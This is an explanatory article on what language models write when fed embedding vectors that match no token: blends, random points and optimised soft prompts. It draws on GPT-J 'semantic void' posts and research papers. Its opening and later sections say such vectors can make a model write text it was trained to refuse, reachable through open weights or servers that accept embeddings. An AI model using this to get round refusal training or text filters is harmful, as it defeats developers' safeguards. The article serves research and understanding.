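# Feeding arbitrary vectors to language models: what they write, and what it means for safety

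## What does a language model read in place of words?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next word. Chatbots and coding assistants produce their replies by running such a network repeatedly, adding one word or part of a word each time. The network does arithmetic on vectors, which are fixed-length lists of numbers, so the software around it first converts the user's words to vectors by looking them up in a table. The table holds a limited number of vectors, but the arithmetic works on any vector of the right length. Anyone who can skip the lookup can therefore give the model an input that corresponds to no text.

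Some researchers do this to learn how models represent meaning, and engineers train input vectors to fit a model to a task with little compute. Some vectors also make a model produce text that its developer trained it to refuse. This matters for AI safety because developers have built their safeguards mostly around text: they train models to decline harmful requests, scan prompts with filters, and use red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

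### From text to the first layer

The conversion starts with a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens, which are entries in the model's fixed vocabulary such as words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give two reasons why whole words make an awkward vocabulary. First, Chinese, Japanese and Thai put no spaces between words, and experts disagree about where a word ends. For example, a short Chinese sentence about Yao Ming reaching the finals has three words under one standard and five under another. Second, the number of distinct words keeps growing as a collection of text grows, somewhat faster than the square root of its length, so no list of words is ever complete. A tokenizer that uses pieces of words can assemble a word that its vocabulary lacks. English tokens mostly match whole words, often with a space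 attached. German tokens are smaller. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

Every token has a number. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the text "thanks for all the" becomes the numbers 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. The software then fetches the rows with those numbers from the embedding matrix, usually written E, which has one row per token and one column per coordinate of the model's vectors. The values in these rows start out random, as the tutorial *Chapter 3 · Embeddings* points out, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network. The four fetched rows are stacked to form the input matrix X, which the rest of the computation uses instead of the text.

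The row for "the" is the same wherever the word appears in a sentence, so the model also needs information about order. The simplest design gives each position its own vector and adds it to the row from the table. Many newer models introduce position later, in the attention layers, where each position collects information from the ones before it. Whether an input matches a token depends on its vector before any position information is added.

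GPT-J, an open model from 2021, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and vectors of 4,096 coordinates (Wang and Komatsuzaki, 2021, *GPT-J 6B*). Its matrix has 50,400 rows, but the tokenizer never selects the last 143, so "row" below means one of the 50,257 in use. These rows contain about 206 million numbers, roughly 3% of the model's parameters. In small recent models, the matrix takes up a far larger share. Qwen3.5-0.8B, for example, has about 248,320 rows of 1,024 coordinates, which make up roughly 30% of its parameters. GPT-J passes X through 28 layers in turn, and each layer takes in a 4,096-coordinate vector per position and outputs another of the same size.

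### The lookup as a multiplication

Fetching a token's row from E is equivalent to multiplying E by a one-hot vector. This vector has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for each of the others. The multiplication scales each row of E by the matching entry and adds up the results. Since every row except the chosen token's is multiplied by 0, the sum is the chosen token's row.

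Now replace the one-hot vector with any list of weights p. The same multiplication gives

x = pE = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_V e_V,

where e₁ to e_V are the rows of E and V is the number of tokens. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, x is a weighted average of token vectors, and the name for it here is a blended token. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026), which concerns models that generate text by gradually cleaning up noisy vectors, applies this formula to a whole sequence at once. It writes M = PE, where each row of P holds the model's current probabilities for the token at one position. A blend of that sort is the average vector that one would get by drawing a token from those probabilities many times and looking it up each time.

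The network after the lookup works the same way for a blend as for a word. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) writes the whole model as h(X) = g(XW_E), where X is the stack of one-hot vectors, W_E is the embedding matrix, and g is everything else. The input is discrete only because X must be one-hot. The function g consists of multiplications, additions and smooth functions such as exponentials, which are defined for any real numbers. No step in g compares a vector with the table or rounds it to the nearest row.

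In the common design that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the first block begins by normalising each vector, subtracting the mean of its coordinates and dividing by their standard deviation. Doubling a vector's length therefore does not change the input to the first attention layer. But the block adds its result to the original, unnormalised vector, so length does affect later layers.

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, use the term "valid embeddings" for the finite set of vectors that the lookup can return, which are the rows of the embedding matrix. An off-vocabulary vector is an input vector that equals none of these rows. Marro and colleagues defined a version of the transformer (the standard language-model architecture) for continuous input, and found that nothing in the construction relied on the inputs being valid embeddings. They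 fed intermediate vectors to existing models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, without changing any weights. One of their inputs was a point on the straight line between the vectors for "apples" and "bananas", which matches no token.

### Three words in two dimensions

A vocabulary of three tokens with two coordinates each is small enough to draw. If *cat* is at (1, 1), *dog* at (5, 1) and *fish* at (1, 5), the three tokens are the corners of a triangle.

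| Weights on cat, dog, fish | Resulting vector | Where it lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 0 | (5, 1) | On the corner for *dog*: a valid embedding |
| ½, ¼, ¼ | (2, 2) | Inside the triangle: a blended token |
| 0, ½, ½ | (3, 3) | On the edge between *dog* and *fish*: also a blended token |
| −1, 1, 1 | (5, 5) | Outside the triangle |

The first coordinate of the second row is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 5 + ¼ × 1 = 2, and the other entries work the same way. No blend can reach (5, 5), whose coordinates add up to 10. The coordinates of *cat* add up to 2, and those of *dog* and *fish* add up to 6 each, so the coordinates of any blend add up to at most 6. Reaching (5, 5) requires a negative weight, as in the table, or weights that sum to more than one, as in five times *cat*.

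The same holds in any number of dimensions. Non-negative weights that sum to one produce exactly the vectors in the region that the token vectors enclose, called their convex hull. Unrestricted weights produce every vector, provided that E has as many linearly independent rows as it has columns. GPT-J has 50,257 rows and 4,096 columns, so this would fail only if all the rows lay in a subspace of fewer than 4,096 dimensions. Writing x = pE therefore usually places no limit on x when p is unrestricted.

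Each point inside the triangle has exactly one set of blending weights, because three corners are the fewest that can enclose an area in the plane. But GPT-J has many more tokens than dimensions, so different sets of weights can produce the same vector. By Carathéodory's theorem, any blend of all 50,257 token vectors is also a blend of at most 4,097 of them. The network receives only the vector x, not the weights that produced it.

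A blend can also equal a row of the embedding matrix. If the toy vocabulary had a fourth token, *pet*, at (2, 2), then half *cat*, a quarter *dog* and a quarter *fish* would add up to its embedding, and the model could not tell the blend from the word *pet*. With 4,096 coordinates, such an exact match would be very unlikely.

### How many inputs there are

The number of possible text prompts is finite. GPT-J has 50,257 possible one-token prompts, about 2.5 billion of two tokens, and about 10⁴⁷ of ten. Its context holds 2,048 tokens, and the number of prompts of that length has 9,629 digits.

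Vectors form a continuum, so in theory even one input position has infinitely many possible values. The actual number is finite because computers store each coordinate with limited precision. At 16 bits per coordinate, a common setting, one GPT-J input vector can take more than 10¹⁹⁶⁰⁰ different values, which is more than the number of possible full-length text prompts.

Counting puts a real limit on what text prompts can do. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that for any model, once an answer is long enough compared with the prompt, some answers exist that no such short prompt can make likely. The reason is that there are fewer short prompts than long answers. GPT-J's numbers show how lopsided this gets. For each prompt, the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so at most one answer can have a probability above one half.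 There are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts and about 10⁹⁴ twenty-token texts, which means that almost none of those texts is the probable reply to any ten-token prompt. (Nearly all of them are gibberish, admittedly, so nobody is likely to miss them.)

In theory, this argument does not apply to free vectors, because there are infinitely many of them. A given model still might not be able to write every possible text, because its weights might map all of these vectors onto a narrow range of replies. Only experiments can show how wide that range is. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), an early paper on trained prompts, ranks free input vectors as more expressive than text prompts but less expressive than a method that also sets values inside the network's later layers.

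### Strange input, ordinary output

The model produces its output in the same way however odd the input is. The network uses the final vector at the last position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, often by multiplying the vector by the transpose of the embedding matrix. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. In an illustration by Jurafsky and Martin, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the context, and runs the network again.

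So the model's output consists of ordinary tokens even when the input vector matches no token. From the second step onwards, the context also contains the valid embedding of every token generated so far. A model that has learned to continue English will tend to continue its own first words in English, so fluent output is weak evidence that the input vector meant anything. *Mapping the semantic void* (mwatkins, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-J produced definitions when prompted to define vectors that match no token.

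### Where off-vocabulary vectors come from

People make these vectors in three main ways. Blending averages the vectors of several tokens. Random displacement moves a vector by a random amount in a random direction. A later post in the same series, *Mapping the semantic void III*, did this repeatedly to GPT-J embeddings, at various distances, to measure how the meaning decays. Optimisation adjusts the coordinates little by little to bring the model's output closer to a goal, while the model's weights stay fixed. The result is called a soft prompt. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) writes the full input with a soft prompt as [e₁, …, e_m, Emb(x₁), …, Emb(x_L)], which is m free vectors followed by the looked-up rows for an ordinary prompt of L tokens.

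These labels describe how a vector was made, and they can overlap. A soft prompt, for example, may start as the embeddings of a real sentence, which optimisation then changes into vectors that are not in the embedding table.

Someone typing into a chat window can do none of this, because the provider's tokenizer converts all input into token numbers, each of which selects a row of E. Supplying other vectors requires control over the step after the lookup, and the most direct way to get it is to run the model oneself. Anyone can do this with GPT-J because it is an open-weight model, meaning its parameters are available to download. Running the model gives a person white-box access, which is access to its weights and internal values as well as its replies. They can then read E, compute blends, insert any vector at any position, and calculate how a small change in each coordinate would shift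 the output. Optimisation usually relies on this last calculation.

The other way to give a model vectors is through a server that accepts them from users. *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, part of the documentation for vLLM, a program for running language models, describes such an option, which the operator has to switch on. The user sends vectors and gets text back, without necessarily seeing the weights. If the weights are secret, the user doesn't know where in the space the tokens lie and is more or less guessing. If the server runs an open-weight model, the user can download a copy, use it to work out the vectors, and send them to the server.

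## What does a model write when the input vector stands for no word?

A vector that stands for no word may lie between two similar words, or so far from every token that nothing in the model's training resembled it. Models write fluent text in both cases. If the vector is close to real words, the text changes with it in ways that make sense. Models given a distant vector mostly write a few stock phrases, which seem to depend more on the prompt and the model's usual phrasing than on the vector.

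### Between apples and bananas

Marro and colleagues put their blends of "apples" and "bananas" into ordinary sentences and recorded how the next-token probabilities changed as the blend moved from one word to the other. They used six models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B, Phi-3 Medium, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. In the prompts below, ★ stands for the blend, and the replies come from Llama 3 8B.

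| Prompt | Reply as ★ moves from "apples" to "bananas" |
| --- | --- |
| Are ★ red? | Shifts smoothly from "yes" to "no" |
| Are ★ a fruit? | "Yes" all the way |
| The most common colour for ★ is | Red at one end, yellow at the other, green in between |
| Alice bought some ★ at the | An ordinary continuation all the way |

Gemma 7B and Mistral also answered "green" in the middle, and Gemma 2 partly did. Marro and colleagues infer that these models contain knowledge of a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow. A simpler explanation also fits. Apples and unripe bananas can both be green, so "green" may be fairly probable at both ends of the line. It would then become the most probable answer where "red" has dropped below it and "yellow" has not yet risen above it, even if the models contain no knowledge of a third fruit.

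The blend might also have been so close to another word, such as "pears", that the models processed it as that word. To check, Marro and colleagues gave the models the prompt "Repeat the word ★". Only tokens related to apples and bananas had more than negligible probability, which makes this explanation unlikely.

Other pairs gave similar results. The models always treated a blend of "cats" and "dogs" as an animal, but whether they said it meows depended on where the blend lay between the two words. Marro and colleagues also blended logical operators, such as AND with OR, and got "fuzzy" operators whose results lay somewhere between true and false. However, the models often got the unblended operators wrong, so it is hard to tell whether these results reflect fuzzy logic or the models' weakness at logic.

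These are all single examples. To get quantitative results, Marro and colleagues assembled 50 pairs of objects and wrote four yes-or-no questions for each pair: one about a property both objects have, one about a property neither has, one about a property only the first has, and one about a property only the second has. They then moved from one object's question to the other's in 40 steps. This works only if both questions have the same number of tokens, so only 712 of the 1,200 records across the six models were usable.

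If a blend merely mixed the answers for its two words, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" would each stay between their values at the two ends of the line. In 148 of the 712 records (21%), at least one of them fell outside that range by five percentage points or more. The share was 32% for Llama 3 and 10% for Gemma 2. Marro and colleagues conclude that simple mixing cannot explain the results. That seems right, but falling outside the range doesn't require a new concept. Both probabilities can fall if the model becomes more likely to give some third reply, and the count includes such cases.

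The replies also changed less gradually than "smooth" suggests. Marro and colleagues divided the steepest slope along each line by the total change. On a line of length one, a steady change would score 1, and a jump within a single step would score 40. The average was 6.2, so much of the change tended to happen in a short stretch of the line.

### Words with a shorter duration

Marro and colleagues made another kind of input that no text can produce, by shortening tokens. In an attention layer, each position takes a weighted average of vectors from the positions up to and including its own. Marro and colleagues gave every token k a duration d_k and multiplied its weight by that number:

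y = (d₁a₁v₁ + d₂a₂v₂ + …) / (d₁a₁ + d₂a₂ + …)

Here v_k is the vector that token k contributes, and a_k is the layer's measure of that token's relevance. If every duration is 1, this is ordinary attention. When Marro and colleagues shortened a token, they also moved the later positions closer so that no gap remained.

They then asked Llama 3 how many fruits are mentioned in a sentence that repeats the word "apple" four times. With normal durations, the answer was 4. As the four tokens got shorter, the most probable answer moved through 3 and 2 to 1. In 200 such counting tasks, a model that ignored duration would have given only one answer per task, or about 26% of the possible counts. The six models covered 74% on average, though Mistral and Gemma 7B covered only about half.

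Whole sentences gave a similar result. Given a passage in which Alice buys four things, one per sentence, Llama 3 counted fewer purchases as the sentences got shorter. Llama 2 normally begins its answer to 24 + 13 with a 3, for 37, but when the two tokens of "13" were short enough, it began with a 2, as if it were adding a single digit. Across a larger set of sums, this happened cleanly in 79% of the records where the model originally had the first digit right. The figure for Llama 3 was only 26%, probably because its tokenizer makes "13" a single token instead of one token per digit.

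Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that models have a notion of half a word, which people lack. It could also be a by-product of how models count. If a model estimates the number of apples from the total attention that the "apple" tokens attract, then halving each token's weight would have the same effect as removing half of the apples. The experiment shows that these models respond smoothly to inputs outside their training, but the shortened tokens still have valid embeddings, so it reveals little about vectors that match no word.

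### Blends of unrelated words

A vector between "apple" and "banana" has an obvious reading because the two fruits have a lot in common. *Mapping the semantic void II* (mwatkins, 2024) used GPT-J to blend all 45 pairs of ten largely unrelated words, including "broccoli", "transistor", "laundry" and "Laos". At nine points between each pair, GPT-J completed a sentence that began by introducing a typical definition of the blend. The sampling temperature was zero, so the software always picked the most probable next token.

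At points between the vectors for "radio" and "laundry", GPT-J defined a broadcast medium or station up to the halfway point. One step later it wrote "a place where people go to buy or sell things", and at the next step "a place where clothes are washed". Most pairs had a border like this near the middle, with no mixture of the two meanings. When mwatkins took smaller steps across several of these borders, there was still no mixture. A few pairs did produce mixtures. Between "Laos" and "trumpet", GPT-J described a trumpet-like instrument from the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia, and between "broccoli" and "purple" it described a dark-coloured leafy vegetable.

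These hard borders are compatible with the smooth transitions in Llama 3. Marro and colleagues recorded probabilities, which can fall gradually from 90% to 10%. At temperature zero, the output is the same whether the leading token has a probability of 51% or 99%, so a gradual change in probability shows up as a sudden switch in the output. The experiments also used different words and models. A fair comparison would record probabilities for unrelated word pairs, or definitions for related ones.

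Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues (2026) use blends of whole texts to generate training data in *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks*. They average the embeddings of two maths problems position by position, after weighting each token by the attention it receives. They then prompt the model to copy its input, and it turns the averaged vectors into text. A larger model uses this text and the two original problems to write a new problem for training. Mistral 7B solved 62% of a standard set of school maths problems after training on 500 examples made this way, against 35% after training on 500 made from randomly chosen problems. With 4,500 examples, the scores were 75% and 72%. Jayaraman and colleagues also picked their starting problems from topics with few examples in the training data, so the gain doesn't show how much the blended text contributed.

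At some borders between two words, GPT-J wrote a definition that fitted neither. Halfway between "London" and "transistor", for example, it described a person belonging to a group with authority over another group. GPT-J writes similar definitions for vectors almost everywhere in its input space, except near real words.

### Random points at 112 distances

The discovery was a side effect of research on spelling. In 2023, mwatkins was changing GPT-J's embeddings to make the model get a word's first letter wrong, and wanted to know whether the word kept its meaning. After small changes to the embedding of "hatred", GPT-J still defined the word as a strong feeling of dislike. After larger changes the definition became circular, and eventually it described a person who belongs to a group. Moving the embedding in a random direction had the same effect. The definition seemed to depend on the embedding's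 distance from the centroid, which is the average of all 50,257 token embeddings. About 95% of those embeddings are between 0.9 and 1.1 away from it.

In a systematic survey, mwatkins picked 100 random points at each of 112 distances from the centroid, from 0.018 to about 22,000. For each point, mwatkins gave GPT-J the prompt "A typical definition of '★' is", with the point's vector in place of the star.

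| Distance from the centroid | What GPT-J mostly wrote |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
| 0.5 | "a person who is a member of a group", and variants |
| About 1, where the tokens are | Still mostly membership, with some power and authority, states of being, and being able to do something |
| 1 to 2.4 | Religious orders, royalty, discrimination, holes and landscape features join in, then animals and plants |
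| 2 to 200 | Small things, often round, flat, sharp or yellowish-white |
| Over 500 | Members of a group with some common characteristic |

The definitions varied most at distances of 5 to 10, well outside the region where the tokens are. Some were oddly specific, such as a small round hole or a flat yellowish-white piece of metal, and very few mentioned modern technology. mwatkins described the pattern as a crude and "rather bizarre" ontology (a scheme of what kinds of things exist), arranged in layers around the centroid, but did not explain it and invited readers to suggest an explanation.

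The wording of the prompt mattered mainly near the centroid. At a distance of 0.1, a prompt that began "According to the dictionary" produced "'to be' or 'to become'" about 90% of the time, and no replies described people in groups. A prompt naming the Oxford English Dictionary produced "'to be' or 'to have'" in 95% of cases. Further out, all three prompts produced similar replies, describing the same holes, small objects and pieces of cloth. At a distance of 10,000, over three quarters of the replies to the dictionary prompt described a member of something.

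A reader called Beige pointed out that all three prompts ask for a definition. That alone could explain some of the simplicity, because dictionary entries often begin with plain, general words. Beige suggested using the vector as the name of a character in a very short story, or as part of the description of a place. If the model also treated the vector as a hole or a piece of metal there, the definition would be more credible.

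The survey's most surprising results come from around distance 1, where the real words are. In *Mapping the semantic void III*, GPT-J defined 1,000 random points between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid. Four themes covered 93.7% of the definitions: membership (62.9%), being able to do something (13.4%), making something (10.5%), and states of being (6.9%). The definitions almost never described anything as concrete as a vegetable or an electronic part, even though "broccoli" and "transistor" lie at the same distance.

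### Shells in high dimensions

Part of the mystery comes from how points are distributed in high dimensions. The first post reported that GPT-J's tokens occupy a thin shell of radius 2 around the origin (the point where all coordinates are zero) and also a thin shell of radius 1 around their centroid (their average). It illustrated the overlap of the two shells as a ring. A reader, leogao, replied that any Gaussian cloud, meaning points scattered at random around a centre with a bell-curve spread in every coordinate, looks like this in high dimensions. leogao generated 10,000 such points in 1,000 dimensions and found the same two-shell pattern, with all the points about 100 from the origin and about 32 from their centroid.

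A squared distance is the sum of one contribution per coordinate. Over thousands of coordinates, the large and small contributions average out, so almost every point is almost the same distance from any given reference point. Random directions in such a space are also nearly at right angles to each other. These two facts are enough to reproduce GPT-J's measurements. The centroid is 1.718 from the origin, and the average token is 1.003 from the centroid. If those two lines meet at a right angle, a typical token should be √(1.718² + 1.003²) ≈ 1.99 from the origin by Pythagoras's theorem, and the measured figure is about 2. Two tokens in unrelated directions from the centroid should be 1.003 × √2 ≈ 1.418 apart, and mwatkins found an average of 1.419 across ten million sampled pairs.

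The post now includes a note conceding the point about the shells. The random cloud does not explain why the centroid is so far from the origin. Dmitry Vaintrob, another reader, guessed that training gives all words a shared component, perhaps one that signals the presence of a concept.

The same arithmetic explains why random points near distance 1 from the centroid produce such dull output. Such a point is about 1.42 from nearly every token, as far as two unrelated words are from each other, so it isn't close to any word even though its distance from the centroid is typical of a token. *Mapping the semantic void III* tested how far an embedding can move before the model stops defining the original word. It pushed ten word embeddings in random directions while keeping their distance from the centroid the same. Hardly any trace of the original definition was left after a displacement of 1,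 which is an angle of 60 degrees measured from the centroid. Almost all random points are farther from any given word than that, at close to 90 degrees.

The geometry explains the ring but not the definitions GPT-J writes for vectors that resemble no word.

### What layer normalisation does to a long vector

Several readers suspected layer normalisation, which removes a vector's length before the first attention layer and again before each later block. Apart from a trained adjustment to each coordinate, it turns both (2, 4, 6, 8) and (20, 40, 60, 80) into roughly (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). Joseph Miller commented on the first post that this could make distances in the raw space misleading.

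GPT-J defines points close to the centroid in the same way because they all lie in nearly the same direction from the origin. A point 0.1 away from the centroid differs from it in direction by about 3 degrees, so a hundred random points at that distance are nearly identical inputs.

At large distances, direction changes little. The angle between a random point and the centroid's direction grows only from about 80 degrees at distance 10 to about 90 degrees at distance 10,000. The definitions change a lot over that range, from small round objects to members of groups, so the vector's length must cause the change, through its effect on the later layers.

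In a comment on the second post, a reader called jacob_drori suggested how this might happen, but said the idea was untested. When GPT-J processes the prompt, an attention layer might add a marker to the vector at the star's position, meaning roughly "this is the word to define". A later layer would detect the marker and retrieve the word's meaning from that position. Blocks add their results to the original vector at its full length, so the longer that vector is, the smaller the marker's share of the sum. If the marker has length 1 and is at right angles to the vector, its length is 45% of the sum's when the vector has length 2, but only 0.1% when the vector has length 1,000. In the second case, the next normalisation would shrink the marker to almost nothing. The later layer would then fail to detect a word to define, and the model would write something generic.

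In the second post, mwatkins also moved ten embeddings straight towards the centroid and straight away from it, and the results fit the idea well. The model described "broccoli" as a vegetable at distances from about 0.53 to 145, although the word's real distance is about 1. Moving outwards soon leaves the direction nearly constant, so the meaning should survive until the vector is long enough to overwhelm the marker. "Broccoli" and several other words lost their meaning at between 100 and 230 times the normal distance. The change was abrupt. The model described "transistor" as a device for amplifying or weakening electrical signals at a distance of 126.42 and as a person in a group of similar people at 126.47. As with the blends, though, even a gradual loss would look sudden at temperature zero.

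In the first post, GPT-J defined the zero vector as a member of a group, but gave a wide range of definitions for points only 0.05 from zero. Layer normalisation may also explain this difference. It scales a tiny vector up to full size before the first block processes it, but scaling cannot change a vector of zeros.

### Nothing between the quotation marks

At first mwatkins called jacob_drori's account the best so far, but a later result seemed to count against it. When there was nothing between the quotation marks, GPT-J completed the definition with "A person who is a member of a group." That prompt contains only ordinary tokens, whose vectors all have normal length, so no strange vector could be upsetting the normalisation. *What's up with all the non-Mormons?*, an April 2024 follow-up by mwatkins, concludes that layer normalisation cannot play a central part.

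The conclusion goes too far. The empty prompt does show that GPT-J can produce its usual definition without any unusual input. But if normalisation hides an overlong vector from the later layers, those layers are in much the same position as when the prompt contains no word, so the output should be similar, as jacob_drori's account predicts. Normalisation would explain how the vector gets lost, and the empty prompt shows what GPT-J writes once that has happened. The follow-up itself suggests something very similar when it compares the model to someone "guessing the definition of a word they can't see or hear".

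The follow-up repeated the survey on sixteen base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. They were GPT-J, two sizes of GPT-2, seven of Pythia, four versions of OpenLLaMA, Mistral 7B and StableLM 3B. For each model, mwatkins sampled 50 points at each of several distances. By far the most common theme was people who belong or don't belong to groups. Eight of the models at some point defined a vector, in identical words, as a person outside the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and nine produced "a person who is not a member of the clergy". But at large distances, both GPT-2 models and the three largest Pythia models wrote nonsense and stray characters instead of definitions.

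The models wrote many of the same phrases when the prompt had nothing between the quotation marks. Pythia 2.8B and 12B again wrote about non-Mormons. Outsiders could not feed vectors to the base version of GPT-4, but it wrote about non-members of the clergy in response to nearly a dozen wordings of the empty prompt.

One reader thought the model mentioned Mormons because of the low temperature. Choosing the most probable token at every step can lead to a phrase that is improbable as a whole. "A person who is not a member of the" is a bland opening, "Church of" is a likely continuation, and few well-known names can follow. Samples from GPT-4's base version partly support this explanation. When given an opening that ended at the word "Church", it continued with the Latter-day Saints in over 30% of samples and with the Church of England in nearly all the others. The training text probably matters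 too. Another reader gave the empty prompt to cosmo-1b, a small model trained mostly on text written by other models, and got "the set of all functions from X to Y".

Some definitions contradicted themselves, such as "a thing that is not a thing", which Pythia 2.8B wrote for its centroid. A reader suggested that the model begins with a common pattern, "a thing that is not …", then attends back to the word for a detail to add and, if there is none, repeats an earlier word, as models tend to do. This could be tested by stopping the model from attending to the first "thing". If the explanation is right, the ending should become more sensible, whereas a vector that really stood for a contradictory concept would keep its contradictory definition.

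The work on the sixteen models is the closest thing to a replication, and the newest of those models date from 2023. Nobody appears to have published the same survey for a model from 2025 or 2026. Repeating the survey on assistants would be especially useful, because their further training might teach them to point out that the word is missing.

### Tokens that behave like empty space

The survey could not include GPT-3 because OpenAI had not released the model's embedding matrix. Instead, mwatkins used glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that cause odd behaviour in a model. The best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", the username of someone who posted very often on a Reddit forum devoted to counting. Names like this appeared often enough in the text used to build the tokenizer to get their own entries, but rarely or never in the models' training data, so their embeddings stayed near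 their random starting values. In early 2023, ChatGPT failed when asked to repeat one of these strings, until an update on 14 February mostly fixed the problem.

In GPT-J, many glitch tokens are unusually close to the centroid, and some are unusually far from it. The glitch token "inventoryQuantity", for example, is at a distance of 0.326. If GPT-3's glitch tokens were also unusually close or far, they should produce the same stock definitions as random vectors in GPT-J, and they did. GPT-3 defined " guiActiveUn" as a person outside a particular group, "inventoryQuantity" as a small, usually round ornament, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "a person who is not a member of the dominant culture".

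This is indirect evidence about GPT-3, since nobody outside OpenAI could measure where its tokens were. But it shows that having a row in the embedding matrix is not enough to give a vector meaning. A glitch token had a valid embedding, and users could type it into a chat window, but it was about as meaningless to the model as a random point because training had never given it a meaning. A vector can also have meaning without having a row in the matrix. Llama 3 treated the blend of "cats" and "dogs" as an animal, though the blend has no row.

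### When a definition counts as evidence

These models write a definition even when there is nothing to define, so it is better to test a vector's meaning by checking how the text changes with the vector and whether the model uses the vector consistently in other sentences.

Random vectors pass only a weak version of this test. When *Mapping the semantic void III* added a very small random displacement to vectors with unusual definitions, GPT-J mostly repeated the same definition word for word, and larger displacements gradually eroded it. GPT-J defined one such vector, at distance 2, as a flat-bottomed boat for fishing or carrying goods. This shows that the definition depends on the vector, but it doesn't prove that GPT-J has a concept of a boat at that point, because any smooth function gives similar outputs for similar inputs. It would help to know whether GPT-J writes about water when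 someone in a story climbs into the ★, but the posts don't try this.

Models write much more meaningful output when the vector is near a real word. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) had models rate words on scales such as soft–hard and kind–cruel, then shifted the words' embeddings along one scale and had the models rate them again. The ratings on the other scales also moved, in proportion to how closely each scale's direction matched the direction of the shift, a pattern that stock phrases could not produce. For example, a shift towards "hard" should make a word seem more cruel if the two directions are similar, but should not change its rating for "foolish" if those directions are at right angles.

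The most convincing cases involve vectors trained for a purpose. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model for images and text, new embeddings for the invented words "wug" and "wugs". The model mostly chose the right form in new sentences. After a sentence about feeding one wug yesterday, it completed "Today I fed three hungry" with "wugs", and used "wug" when today's number was one. In one example it ended the sentence early, without using either word. The examples are few and come from the best training run, but they show the model using a vector grammatically, which a definition alone cannot show.

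Researchers can also test a definition directly by putting it in a prompt in place of the vector. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) trained an embedding that made Gemma 3 4B answer in a single sentence, then asked the model for synonyms of the new word. One was "lack", which sounds wrong to a human reader. But when a prompt asked a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a "lack" answer, its median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. So a description can be accurate even if it sounds like nonsense. GPT-J's definitions sound sensible but may be empty, and nobody has tested them this way.

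Researchers who ask models to explain a network's internal vectors face a similar problem. The standard prompt in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is an instruction to describe the "semantic content" of a vector, which presupposes that the vector has some, as a request for a definition does. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared such descriptions with what the describing model could infer from the original text alone, and found that access to the vector added nothing on some tasks.

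## How is a vector found that makes a model write a chosen text?

Researchers can also start from a chosen text and search for a vector that makes the model write it, which reverses the procedure used in the experiments with blended and random vectors. A single vector found this way can make Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from 2024, reproduce more than a thousand tokens without a mistake. The method began as a way to save storage.

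### A cheap substitute for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a task, such as summarising articles, by training its weights further on examples. Each task then needs its own copy of the model, which for GPT-3 means 175 billion numbers. *Prefix-Tuning* proposed leaving the weights unchanged and training a few vectors placed before the input. The idea came from prompting: the word "Barack" makes a model much more likely to write "Obama" next, so the right context might make it perform a whole task. Written instructions mostly failed with the models of the time, but the context could instead be made of vectors that don't correspond to words.

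The trained vectors made GPT-2 turn tables of facts into sentences about as well as fine-tuning did, with 0.1% as many trainable numbers. On news summaries, a different model did slightly worse with trained vectors than with fine-tuning. In both cases, the vectors went into every layer. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) showed in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* that a soft prompt at the input alone could be enough, and called the method prompt tuning.

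Lester and colleagues tested prompt tuning on T5, a family of Google models, using eight English comprehension tasks. Small models did worse with a soft prompt than with fine-tuning, but the gap shrank as the models grew and had closed at the largest size, 11 billion parameters. A five-vector prompt for the largest model has 20,480 numbers, while a fine-tuned copy has 11 billion. That model did well even with a single vector.

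### Downhill in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose the model should write the output y after an input x. The search looks for vectors v that make y as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the loss

L(v) = −log p(y | v, x) = −[log p(y₁ | v, x) + log p(y₂ | v, x, y₁) + …]

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of y, and p is the probability that the model computes with its weights fixed. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. If y has two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the loss is 1 + 3 = 4 bits. The loss is zero when the model gives every token a probability of 1.

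Training a soft prompt for a task means searching for a single v that gives a low total loss over many pairs of inputs x and outputs y. The same method can be used to make the model write one particular text, with no x and that text as y.

Trying vectors at random would take far too long, so the search uses the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss rises or falls as each coordinate of v increases. Backpropagation, which is also used to train a model's weights, calculates the gradient for all 4,096 coordinates in one pass back through the network. The search moves every coordinate a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recalculates the gradient at the new point, and repeats.

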